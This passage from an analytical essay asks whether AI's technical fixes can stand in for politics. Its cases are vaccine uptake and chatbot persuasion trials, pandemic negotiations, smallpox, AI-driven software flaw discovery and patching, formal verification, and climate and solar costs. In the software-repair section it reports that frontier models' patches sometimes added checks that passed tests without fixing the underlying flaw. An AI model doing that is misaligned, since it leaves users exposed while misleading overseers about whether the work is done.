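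These figures weaken the assumption that people will keep using a good invention, but they don't show that the vaccine has failed. Before it was introduced, measles killed 400 to 500 Americans a year in a much smaller population. Countries can also regain elimination status. PAHO's director, Jarbas Barbosa, said that Canada had since stopped the outbreak that caused it to lose its status.

### The Pandemic Agreement

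Governments have tried to learn from the failure to share COVID-19 vaccines. On 20 May 2025 WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding and the world's first. They left the hardest part, an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, for later. The annex would commit countries to share dangerous germs and their genetic sequences quickly. In return, countries would get fair access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from this material. Countries cannot sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex.

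WHO member states had hoped to finish the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex by May 2026. After two more weeks of talks that November, they were still aiming for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, has left WHO.

The dispute is largely about what poorer countries can rely on. Nearly every regional group that spoke at the opening of the September talks raised the subject of contracts, according to *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026). A few days earlier, the European Union's negotiator had warned that ideological polarisation over access to pathogens might derail the agreement (Cullinan, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*, 2026). The talks seem to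 have been calmer than that. The September session ended without consensus, but delegates thought their positions were moving closer, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026).

Love's (2026) briefing note for the negotiators, *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that the bargain is badly designed. Threatening to withhold a pathogen gives a country little leverage, because companies can often get the same pathogen elsewhere. It may also be impractical to prove which sample or sequence a company used. Love would instead impose the duty to share when a company applies for approval to sell its product, since governments have real power over manufacturers at that point.

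AI may strengthen this argument. If a company can design a vaccine from a sequence alone, it needs the physical sample less, and the country where the outbreak began has even less to bargain with. Love's proposal would work however the company designed its product. But it would work best if governments with large markets imposed the duty, and most of those governments kept the COVID-19 doses for themselves.

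### Smallpox and the Cold War

The eradication of smallpox shows that governments can cooperate on disease. The Soviet Union proposed a campaign to eradicate smallpox worldwide in 1958, and WHO adopted the goal the following year. In 1967, when WHO stepped up the campaign, smallpox still infected at least 10 million people a year. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, while the United States provided money, experts and the campaign's director, Donald Henderson. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

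The two governments did this during the Cold War, without much trust in each other. While it was donating vaccine, the Soviet Union was secretly preparing smallpox as a weapon, in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention from 1975 onwards. Their cooperation survived because each had something to gain. Both had to keep vaccinating their own people as long as smallpox existed anywhere, which cost the United States alone more than $100 million a year.

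The history of smallpox also counts against the idea that what the world usually lacks is a better invention. Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, about 170 years before the final campaign. Later inventions helped a great deal, especially freeze-dried vaccine that survived tropical heat and a forked needle that volunteers could learn to use quickly. But these were modest improvements of the kind Sarewitz and Nelson's third rule favours, and they worked because governments had agreed on a goal and sent people door to door.

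Smallpox was an unusually easy target, however. It had no animal host, nearly everyone who caught it developed a visible rash, and one vaccination protected people for years. It remains the only human disease that people have eradicated. The campaign against polio began in 1988 and still has not finished. Rival powers can clearly cooperate against a disease when success would save each of them money, but one success and one unfinished campaign are weak evidence that they usually will.

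### Whether AI can persuade people

A supporter may reply that AI could help reduce vaccine refusal as well as design vaccines. A chatbot can answer a worried parent's questions at any hour, as often as the parent asks. Controlled trials of this approach have had mixed results.

In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada whose children had not been vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical and other cancers, or who were unsure whether their children had been. For at least three minutes, one group talked to a chatbot that had been given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating, and another read ordinary government health material. A third group did neither. The researchers asked the parents how likely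 they were to vaccinate the child within a year.

The table shows the increase, in standard deviations, over the group that got nothing. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

| | Straight afterwards | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|
| Government material | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Chatbot with its usual style | 0.48 | No clear effect |
| Chatbot limited to short, informal replies | 0.33 | No clear effect |

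None of the three led more parents to report that their child had been vaccinated. However, 45 days is a short time in which to arrange an appointment, and the trial was too small to rule out a modest effect. More parents also dropped out of the chatbot groups. The comparison with government leaflets is still valuable, because health departments already have them. Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the trial's senior researcher, said in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools* (2026), "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn’t really a fair test." Demsetz likewise argued for comparing real alternatives with each other.

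*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reported a better result from a trial in China, which followed 2,671 parents of girls in 180 school classes in Shanghai and Anhui province. Half the classes got two weeks' access to a chatbot, and the rest got only the usual local promotion. At the end, 7.1% of the parents with the chatbot had booked a vaccination or had their daughter vaccinated, compared with 1.8% of the others. Most of these were bookings, and only 17 girls in the chatbot group had received the injection, compared with one in the other group.

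The chatbot led many more parents to consult a health professional (49.1%, compared with 17.6% in the other group), but it didn't make them more willing to vaccinate. Willingness fell slightly in both groups. The chatbot seems to have helped already willing parents take the next step, which is useful but different from changing the minds of those who object.

The most striking figures come from Hong Kong, where about 68% of South Asian residents who used a chatbot had a flu vaccination within three months, compared with 2% of those who did not, according to *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake*. The very low rate in the comparison group left unusual room for improvement. For comparison, the paper cites a similar programme for older people in the city that had a much smaller effect, with 50.5% vaccinated against 35.5%.

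AI can sometimes change firmly held beliefs too. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot. Participants' belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. The researchers did not measure whether anyone got vaccinated.

Raising American measles coverage from 92.4% to 95% would require about a third of the families with unvaccinated children to vaccinate them (2.6 out of 7.6 percentage points). In China the chatbot added bookings or vaccinations for about one family in nineteen. The comparison is rough, because most of its users were already willing and the trial lasted only two weeks. Newer models may also be more persuasive than the ones in these trials. But whoever runs a chatbot decides what it argues for, and opponents of vaccination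 can use a persuasive one as easily as doctors can. A health department whose leaders distrust vaccines is unlikely to offer parents a chatbot that recommends them.

### How much adoption is enough

Partial adoption of vaccines was enough to prevent most COVID-19 deaths but is not enough to eliminate measles, partly because the two aims differ. Watson and colleagues attributed 79% of the deaths prevented to direct protection of vaccinated people, which doesn't depend on what anyone else does. Eliminating a disease requires stopping its spread, so each person who refuses vaccination makes elimination harder.

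How many people have to accept a vaccine then depends on the disease. Let *R* be the number of people whom one infected person would infect if nobody were immune, and *E* the fraction by which vaccination reduces a person's contribution to the spread. If people mix evenly, an outbreak shrinks once the vaccinated share of the population, *c*, satisfies

*c* > (1 − 1/*R*) / *E*.

The COVID-19 figures below use Moore and colleagues' assumptions about *R* and about protection soon after a second dose. The other figures are typical textbook values.

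| Disease | *R* | *E* | Share who must be vaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, original strain | 2.2 | 0.86 | 63% |
| Smallpox | 5 | 0.95 | 84% |
| Measles | 15 | 0.97 | 96% |
| COVID-19, Delta variant | 6 | 0.86 | 97% |
| COVID-19, Omicron variant | 12 | 0.86 | More than 100%, so impossible |

A better vaccine can therefore replace some political effort, but not all of it. If AI designed a measles vaccine that worked perfectly, the share of people who must be vaccinated would fall from 96% to 93%, which is still above the American figure. A vaccine that blocked all transmission of Omicron would make it possible to stop the variant, but 92% of people would have to take it. Organisation can also reduce the number of people who must be vaccinated. In many places health workers stopped smallpox by finding each case quickly and vaccinating the people around it, without having to reach 84%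 of the population.

Uneven adoption of a vaccine is a moral disaster by most standards, but it would hardly weaken the case for AI if the main fear is human extinction. A vaccine that protected a tenth of the world's people against an engineered plague might be enough for humanity to survive, although billions could die.

How soon a vaccine was available would matter more than how many people eventually accepted it. Scientists reported the Omicron variant in late November 2021, and it was dominant in much of the world within about two months. A pathogen that spread as quickly would be around the world before a vaccine could be made ready for approval in 100 days. Until then, people would have to rely on masks, clean air and staying apart, and governments would have to persuade them to do so.

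## Software repair and clean energy

If technical solutions have an advantage over political ones anywhere, they should have it in software repair and clean energy. A company can repair its own software without another country's permission, and a household can buy solar panels without waiting for a climate treaty.

### From finding a flaw to releasing a repair

A security flaw is a mistake in a program that an attacker can exploit, for example to read private files or take over a computer. Getting rid of one takes four steps:

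1. Somebody finds the flaw and confirms that it is real.
2. Somebody writes a repair, or patch.
3. The program's maintainers, who look after its code, check the patch and release it.
4. Everyone who runs the program installs the new version.

AI has transformed the first step. On CyberGym, an academic test of the ability to find flaws, language models went from finding under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The company has used its Claude models to search open-source programs, whose code anyone may read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the results, which stood like this on 2 November:

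| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed that it was real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a repair | 629 |

The 5,087 reports include 3,225 that Anthropic sent to maintainers without outside review. Maintainers had repaired about 12% of the flaws reported to them. That share should rise because many reports were only weeks old, but so far maintainers have not been catching up. In May they had repaired 75 of the 530 most serious flaws, or 14%, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

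VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. VulnCheck, which sells information about security flaws, counted only 217 repairs in Anthropic's public ledger. That was 15 more than in early September, while the number of possible flaws had grown by nearly 12,000. The ledger probably misses some repairs, since VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic's work. VulnCheck also noted that attackers were known to have used only two of the 442. That may mean most of the flaws were not very dangerous, or that maintainers repaired them before attackers noticed.

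Anthropic's explanation is that people can't check and repair flaws as fast as AI finds them. Some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly, because a serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average. Firms working on their own code did much better, using one of Anthropic's public models to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox. These firms had paid staff and an interest in the result, whereas a volunteer maintainer may have neither time nor money for work that mostly benefits strangers.

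Software repair is speeding up in some places. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in one month. He also said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

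AI could also relieve maintainers by writing the patches. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious and complicated flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and did not wrongly change how the program behaved. Both models had a low success rate. Their patches often blocked one line of attack but left others open, or added a check that passed the tests without removing the cause. The six flaws were unusually hard to fix and stronger models have since appeared, so better AI may well solve this problem. Until then, skilled people have to read each patch before anyone relies on it.

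### Installing the repair

A patch protects only the computers that have it installed. In March 2017 Microsoft released a free patch for a flaw in Windows. In May attackers used that flaw to spread WannaCry, a program that locks a computer's files and demands a ransom. Officials had twice warned National Health Service trusts in England to install the patch, but the attack still disrupted about a third of the 236 trusts, and hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments.

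Organisations are still slow to repair software flaws, even in the devices that connect their networks to the internet, which are among the most exposed. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations fully repaired only about 54% of the flaws in these devices during the year, and took a median of 32 days to do so.

Attackers have always been able to compare a program before and after a repair and work out what was wrong. Anyone who hasn't installed the patch may therefore be in more danger after its release than before, which isn't true of somebody who goes without a new vaccine. AI makes the comparison faster. Suppose that half the computers still lacking a patch receive it every *h* days, and that a working attack appears *t* days after release. The share still vulnerable when the attack appears is

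0.5^(*t*/*h*).

| Attack appears after | Still vulnerable if *h* is 30 days | Still vulnerable if *h* is 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | Almost none |
| 7 days | 85% | 9% |
| 1 day | 98% | 71% |

If AI cuts the time attackers need from a month to a day and users install fixes no faster than before, the share of users who are vulnerable nearly doubles. Installing fixes faster would reduce that share, but finding more flaws would not.

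Automatic updates are the obvious remedy. Like Weinberg's example of the intrauterine device, they require the user to agree only once. They have made repair nearly effortless for phones and home computers. Hospitals and power stations are more cautious, with some reason. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike automatically sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and closing doctors' surgeries. An organisation that tests each update first avoids such accidents but stays vulnerable for longer.

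Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) responds to the same shortage of time. A company that finds a flaw in someone else's program usually gives the maintainers a private deadline before publishing the details. In January 2027, Anthropic will cut its deadline for serious flaws from 90 days to 30, because another AI model is increasingly likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. It makes an exception for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure systems, where a failure could do the most harm.

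Most attackers don't need new flaws. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks, none of which exploited new weaknesses. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency's judgement that "nearly everything the NCSC has seen can be prevented" by good practice. Good practice includes installing updates promptly, requiring more than a password at login and keeping access keys secure. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for long-standing weaknesses and calls for urgent investment.

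The judgement covers only the attacks the agency noticed. The agency also said that the attackers' present tools are noisy and easy to detect, which may not last. A week later, two AI models solved the hardest simulated hacking exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. Nobody had planted a flaw in it for them to find. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the agency then urged organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install patches within hours. Good practice may therefore be enough for now but become too slow by next year.

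For now, software security is held back much more by failure to use existing remedies than by a lack of new ones. The remedies that would stop most attacks are old, cheap and already on sale, and even flaws that AI has found and people have confirmed are still waiting to be repaired. Repairs don't require a treaty, which is a real advantage, but small budgets, busy volunteers and managers with other priorities still get in the way, and the patch went uninstalled in 2017 even though no treaty was needed.

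AI is also part of the danger to software. Defenders may well need AI against attackers who already have it, but that need arises only because AI exists, so it isn't a reason to have built it. AI supports the necessity argument only if it makes software safer than it would have been if neither side had AI.

### Proving that a flaw cannot exist

AI might eventually do that by making whole classes of flaw impossible. Programmers normally look for flaws by running a program on many inputs, but they can't try them all. An input of 100 characters, with 256 possibilities for each, can take about 10²⁴¹ forms. Formal verification instead uses a mathematical proof that covers every input. A simple program checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it.

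Until recently, formal verification took too much expert work for almost everyone. The best-known example, the operating system kernel seL4, took experts 20 person-years to verify. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced in October that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that many programs share. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, notes that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously tests open-source code. Some contained bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and Claude patched them before completing the proofs.

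The proofs show, for example, that a test program built from a library cannot crash with a memory error, which attackers often exploit, on any input up to a set size. They cover programs that do one thing at a time on RISC-V, a relatively simple type of chip. Most laptops and servers use x86 chips, which are harder to describe mathematically. Eight days later, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented a proof covering the whole run of one x86 program, so such proofs may not be limited to RISC-V for long.

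A harder limit is that somebody has to decide what to prove. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficult part becomes describing correctly what the program should do. A program with no memory errors can still send medical records to the wrong person if nobody specified who should receive them.

Proofs could still reduce the work of adoption, unlike finding more flaws. Maintainers have less to review when a patch comes with a checked proof, and users who install one verified version may avoid a long series of later patches. But a hospital that keeps running a ten-year-old version of the library gains nothing from a proof about the new one, and proofs don't help when an employee gives away a password.

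### What AI could save and what it uses

The most careful estimate of how much AI could help climate policy comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. In its April 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the IEA estimated that wide adoption of existing AI applications would cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1.4 billion tons in 2035, about 5% of the total from energy. These applications include software that adjusts a building's heating or runs a factory on less fuel.

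The IEA warned that it saw no momentum towards adoption on that scale, and that without it the effect might be marginal. Many firms lack the data, equipment or trained staff, and regulations or security rules can also hinder adoption. Some of the savings might disappear if cheaper energy led people to use more of it. The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out scientific breakthroughs of the kind Hassabis hopes for.

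The IEA expected electricity use by data centres to cause about 0.3 billion tons of emissions in 2035, or 0.5 billion if AI grew faster. If savings rise in proportion to adoption, adoption would have to reach about 21% of the widespread level assumed in the estimate to offset the lower figure, and about 36% to offset the higher one. Schmidt's bet on AI therefore succeeds only if adoption passes a threshold of about this size, whatever the software can do.

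Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful, estimating in *Green and intelligent* that AI could cut annual emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tons by 2035 in electricity, cars, and meat and dairy alone. Their figure includes greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide, so it is not directly comparable with the IEA's. They also count gains from AI improving new products and speeding up their spread, whereas the IEA counted applications that already exist. They expect data centres to add between 0.4 and 1.6 billion tons, so AI would still reduce emissions overall.

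Nearly all of the gap between their low and high figures comes from food. AI can help design a meat substitute with better taste and texture, but the savings depend on how many people then stop buying beef, which is the largest uncertainty in this technical estimate. Stern and colleagues don't expect markets to produce the savings unaided, and they want governments to direct AI towards them.

Data centres' demand for electricity is much easier to foresee. In November 2026 the IEA projected that it would reach about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 under governments' stated policies, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, so demand would roughly double, with AI facilities accounting for about three-quarters of the increase. The IEA's *Energy and AI* had projected 945 terawatt-hours for 2030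 nineteen months earlier, so the forecast barely changed during a period of rapid progress in AI.

The climate effect of the extra 515 terawatt-hours depends on how they are generated. Coal plants would emit close to half a billion tons of carbon dioxide, gas plants perhaps 0.2 billion, and solar or nuclear plants very little. Utilities, regulators and local councils will make much of that choice. AI companies already deal with them when connecting data centres to the grid, and the IEA lists delays in those connections among the limits on growth. An AI-designed power station would also have to connect to the same grid.

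The emissions also come before the savings, because a data centre uses electricity from the day it opens, while other firms take time to change their equipment. AI could still benefit the climate on balance, since savings of 1.4 billion tons a year would far exceed emissions of 0.3 billion. But those savings depend on thousands of organisations making changes they are not yet making, whereas emissions will reach 0.3 billion tons if present trends continue.

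### How solar power became cheap

Solar power is the best evidence for the supporter's side. In 2019 prices, solar panels cost about $106 per watt of capacity in 1976 and 38 cents in 2019. The price has since fallen much further. In many countries, new solar farms are now the cheapest source of electricity.

The results look much like what Weinberg would have wanted. In 2024 Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels, a huge amount for its electricity system. Households, farms and factories bought most of them because grid power was expensive and unreliable. They did not need to agree about climate change, and no treaty required them to buy panels. Customers who leave the grid stop helping to pay for it, which is a new problem, but the boom shows how fast people can adopt a machine that saves them money.

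Even experts did not expect solar power to get cheaper so quickly. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections that climate modellers had made for the cost of solar power between 2010 and 2020. The modellers expected costs to fall by 2.6% a year on average, and none expected more than 6%, but costs fell by 15% a year. Someone who dismissed hopes for solar power as naive in 2010 would have been badly wrong, which is a good reason not to assume the worst about AI's inventions.

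The price fell largely because people kept buying panels. As a rule of thumb, each doubling of the total number ever made has cut the price by about 20%, so after *n* doublings the price is

*P* = *P*₀ × 0.8ⁿ.

Ten doublings cut the price by 89%, but they require producing about a thousand times as many panels as at the start. Someone has to buy panels before they are cheap enough to be worth buying.

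Governments paid for much of this. American engineers made the first practical silicon cell at Bell Laboratories in 1954, and the space programme bought early panels for satellites. Japan subsidised rooftop systems in the 1990s. In 2000 Germany guaranteed anyone who fed solar power into the grid about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for twenty years. This was several times the price of ordinary electricity, and other customers covered the expense. China then built factories with cheap loans and land from the state, and now has more than 80% of the world's capacity at every stage of solar panel manufacturing.

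Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, tried to separate the causes of the fall in solar panel costs between 1980 and 2012. They worked out how much each physical change, such as thinner silicon or a larger factory, had lowered the cost, and then what had produced that change. Research by governments and companies mattered most until 2001, after which economies of scale became nearly as important. The three researchers concluded that policies to enlarge the market had played a key part, mainly by giving companies a reason to invest in research and bigger factories.

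Solar power therefore belongs partly to each side of the necessity argument. A Pakistani farmer who buys a panel today is taking a technical route, but panels became cheap through decades of public spending and law, which are political alternatives. Better AI in 1980 might have shortened the research, but it would not have built the factories or found customers for the early panels.

The history also counts against a broad pessimism about politics. Governments that were failing to agree on emissions still spent heavily on solar power, because they wanted jobs, exports or their own energy supply. Germany and China didn't need each other's consent, and each country's spending lowered the price for everybody. Their spending produced the kind of by-product that Horton and Keith hoped for from geoengineering. A fair forecast should include self-interested national policies like these as well as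 treaties.

Cheap solar panels have not yet stopped global carbon emissions from rising. Energy-related carbon dioxide emissions reached a record 37.8 billion tons in 2024, according to the IEA, because demand for energy grew and most existing coal plants kept running. Emissions would have been higher without solar power. But buying solar panels does not close coal plants, and governments can find closing a coal plant much harder than approving a solar farm because the plant's workers can vote against them.

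### Politics in climate models

Climate modellers have to account for politics and technology in the same calculation. They use integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, energy and climate on a computer, to look for the cheapest way to keep warming below some limit. Many official statements that a temperature target is still within reach rely on their results.

Keyßer and Lenzen (2021), in *1.5 °C degrowth scenarios suggest the need for new mitigation pathways*, object that climate modellers leave out degrowth, a planned and fairly shared reduction of production and consumption in rich countries. Many people regard degrowth as politically impossible. The scenarios in a 2018 report on 1.5 °C by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) all assumed that the economy would keep growing. To reconcile growth with the target, modellers relied instead on energy use falling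 rapidly relative to output and on removing carbon dioxide from the air. The IPCC put the removal at 100 to 1,000 billion tons over the century in scenarios with little or no overshoot of the target. New methods, such as machines that filter the air, remove at most a few million tons a year.

This is the asymmetry charge applied to climate science. Keyßer and Lenzen support it with a simplified model built on an identity:

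emissions = output × energy per unit of output × emissions per unit of energy.

If output grows, the other two have to fall faster. Suppose emissions must fall by 7% a year. If the economy grows by 2.5% a year, emissions per unit of output must fall by 1 − 0.93/1.025, or about 9.3% a year. If the economy doesn't grow, they must fall by 7% a year. So far they have fallen by roughly 2% a year. Ending growth would make the technical task easier, but the required decline would still be several times faster than any achieved so far.

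Keyßer and Lenzen compared scenarios and found that those with degrowth depended less on rapid gains in efficiency, carbon removal and fast construction of renewable energy. They concluded that degrowth carries fewer of the technical risks, which is unsurprising because a smaller economy needs less of all three. Their comparison did not measure political risk, though they admit that political feasibility remains a substantial difficulty. They have a good case for including degrowth scenarios, but ranking them first on technical risk alone would reverse the fault they criticise in others, because it would leave out political risk.

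Standard scenarios can be generous to politics too. Modellers commonly assume that countries cut emissions wherever this is cheapest, as if every government could impose a high carbon price and enforce it. Bertram, Brutschin and colleagues (2024) replaced that assumption with more realistic ones in *Feasibility of peak temperature targets in light of institutional constraints*. They gave several integrated assessment models the same tasks and proceeded roughly as follows:

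1. They updated the models with actual emissions up to 2023.
2. They found the most ambitious path available if policy worked smoothly everywhere.
3. They added limits on how fast particular technologies could expand and on physical resources.
4. They added institutional limits, which restricted how strongly each region could cut emissions according to the quality of its government.
5. They tested whether favourable changes, such as a faster reduction in energy demand, would help.

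On the most ambitious path, the world had about a 50% chance of keeping peak warming below 1.6 °C. With the feasibility limits, the best chance fell to between 5% and 45%, depending on the model and the limits. Institutional limits reduced it the most. Faster changes in energy demand made it cheaper to stay below 2 °C but did little to improve the chance of staying below 1.6 °C, which suggests that using less energy would not be enough by itself to meet the stricter target.

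The same models that give a 50% chance of meeting the target give a slightly lower chance, or almost none, under other reasonable assumptions, so the 50% figure alone could mislead a reader. The institutional limits delay clean technology as well as carbon taxes, because in these models carbon prices and other policies lead people to replace coal plants and boilers.

An even-handed estimate of what an AI solution could do for the climate would borrow this method. It would begin with the technical potential, then ask how much of it each group of countries could adopt, using the same view of their governments for the technical route and the political alternative. The shares below are invented:

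| | Well-governed countries | Middling countries | Badly governed countries | Share of potential achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the possible savings | 30% | 50% | 20% | |
| Adopt a cheap battery that firms buy for themselves | 80% | 70% | 50% | 69% |
| Adopt a fusion plant that needs licences and public finance | 60% | 30% | 5% | 34% |
| Impose an effective carbon price | 50% | 20% | 5% | 26% |

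The last column multiplies each country group's share of the savings by its rate of adoption and adds the results. The battery does far better than the carbon price because it depends less on governments, which are equally good or bad in both rows. The fusion plant does only slightly better than the carbon price, and would lose that lead if its technical potential were a quarter smaller than the carbon price's. An estimate in this form would pass Clark's test of consistency, but accurate figures would have to come from evidence about past adoption.

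The estimator should also publish the result without the limits, as Bertram and colleagues did, so that readers can see how much the limits matter. They should also try favourable changes on both sides, such as an unexpectedly cheap reactor or an unexpectedly popular tax. Way and colleagues trace the poor solar forecasts partly to modellers' limits on how fast solar power could spread and how cheap it could become. A limit on what governments can do may prove wrong in the same way.

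The quality of a government is a better predictor of what it can do than of what it wants to do. By most measures the United States has one of the more capable governments in the world, yet it stopped developing mRNA vaccines it had helped fund. An estimate of AI's benefits that rated countries only by competence would not have predicted that decision, nor would it predict a capable government choosing to protect its coal mines.
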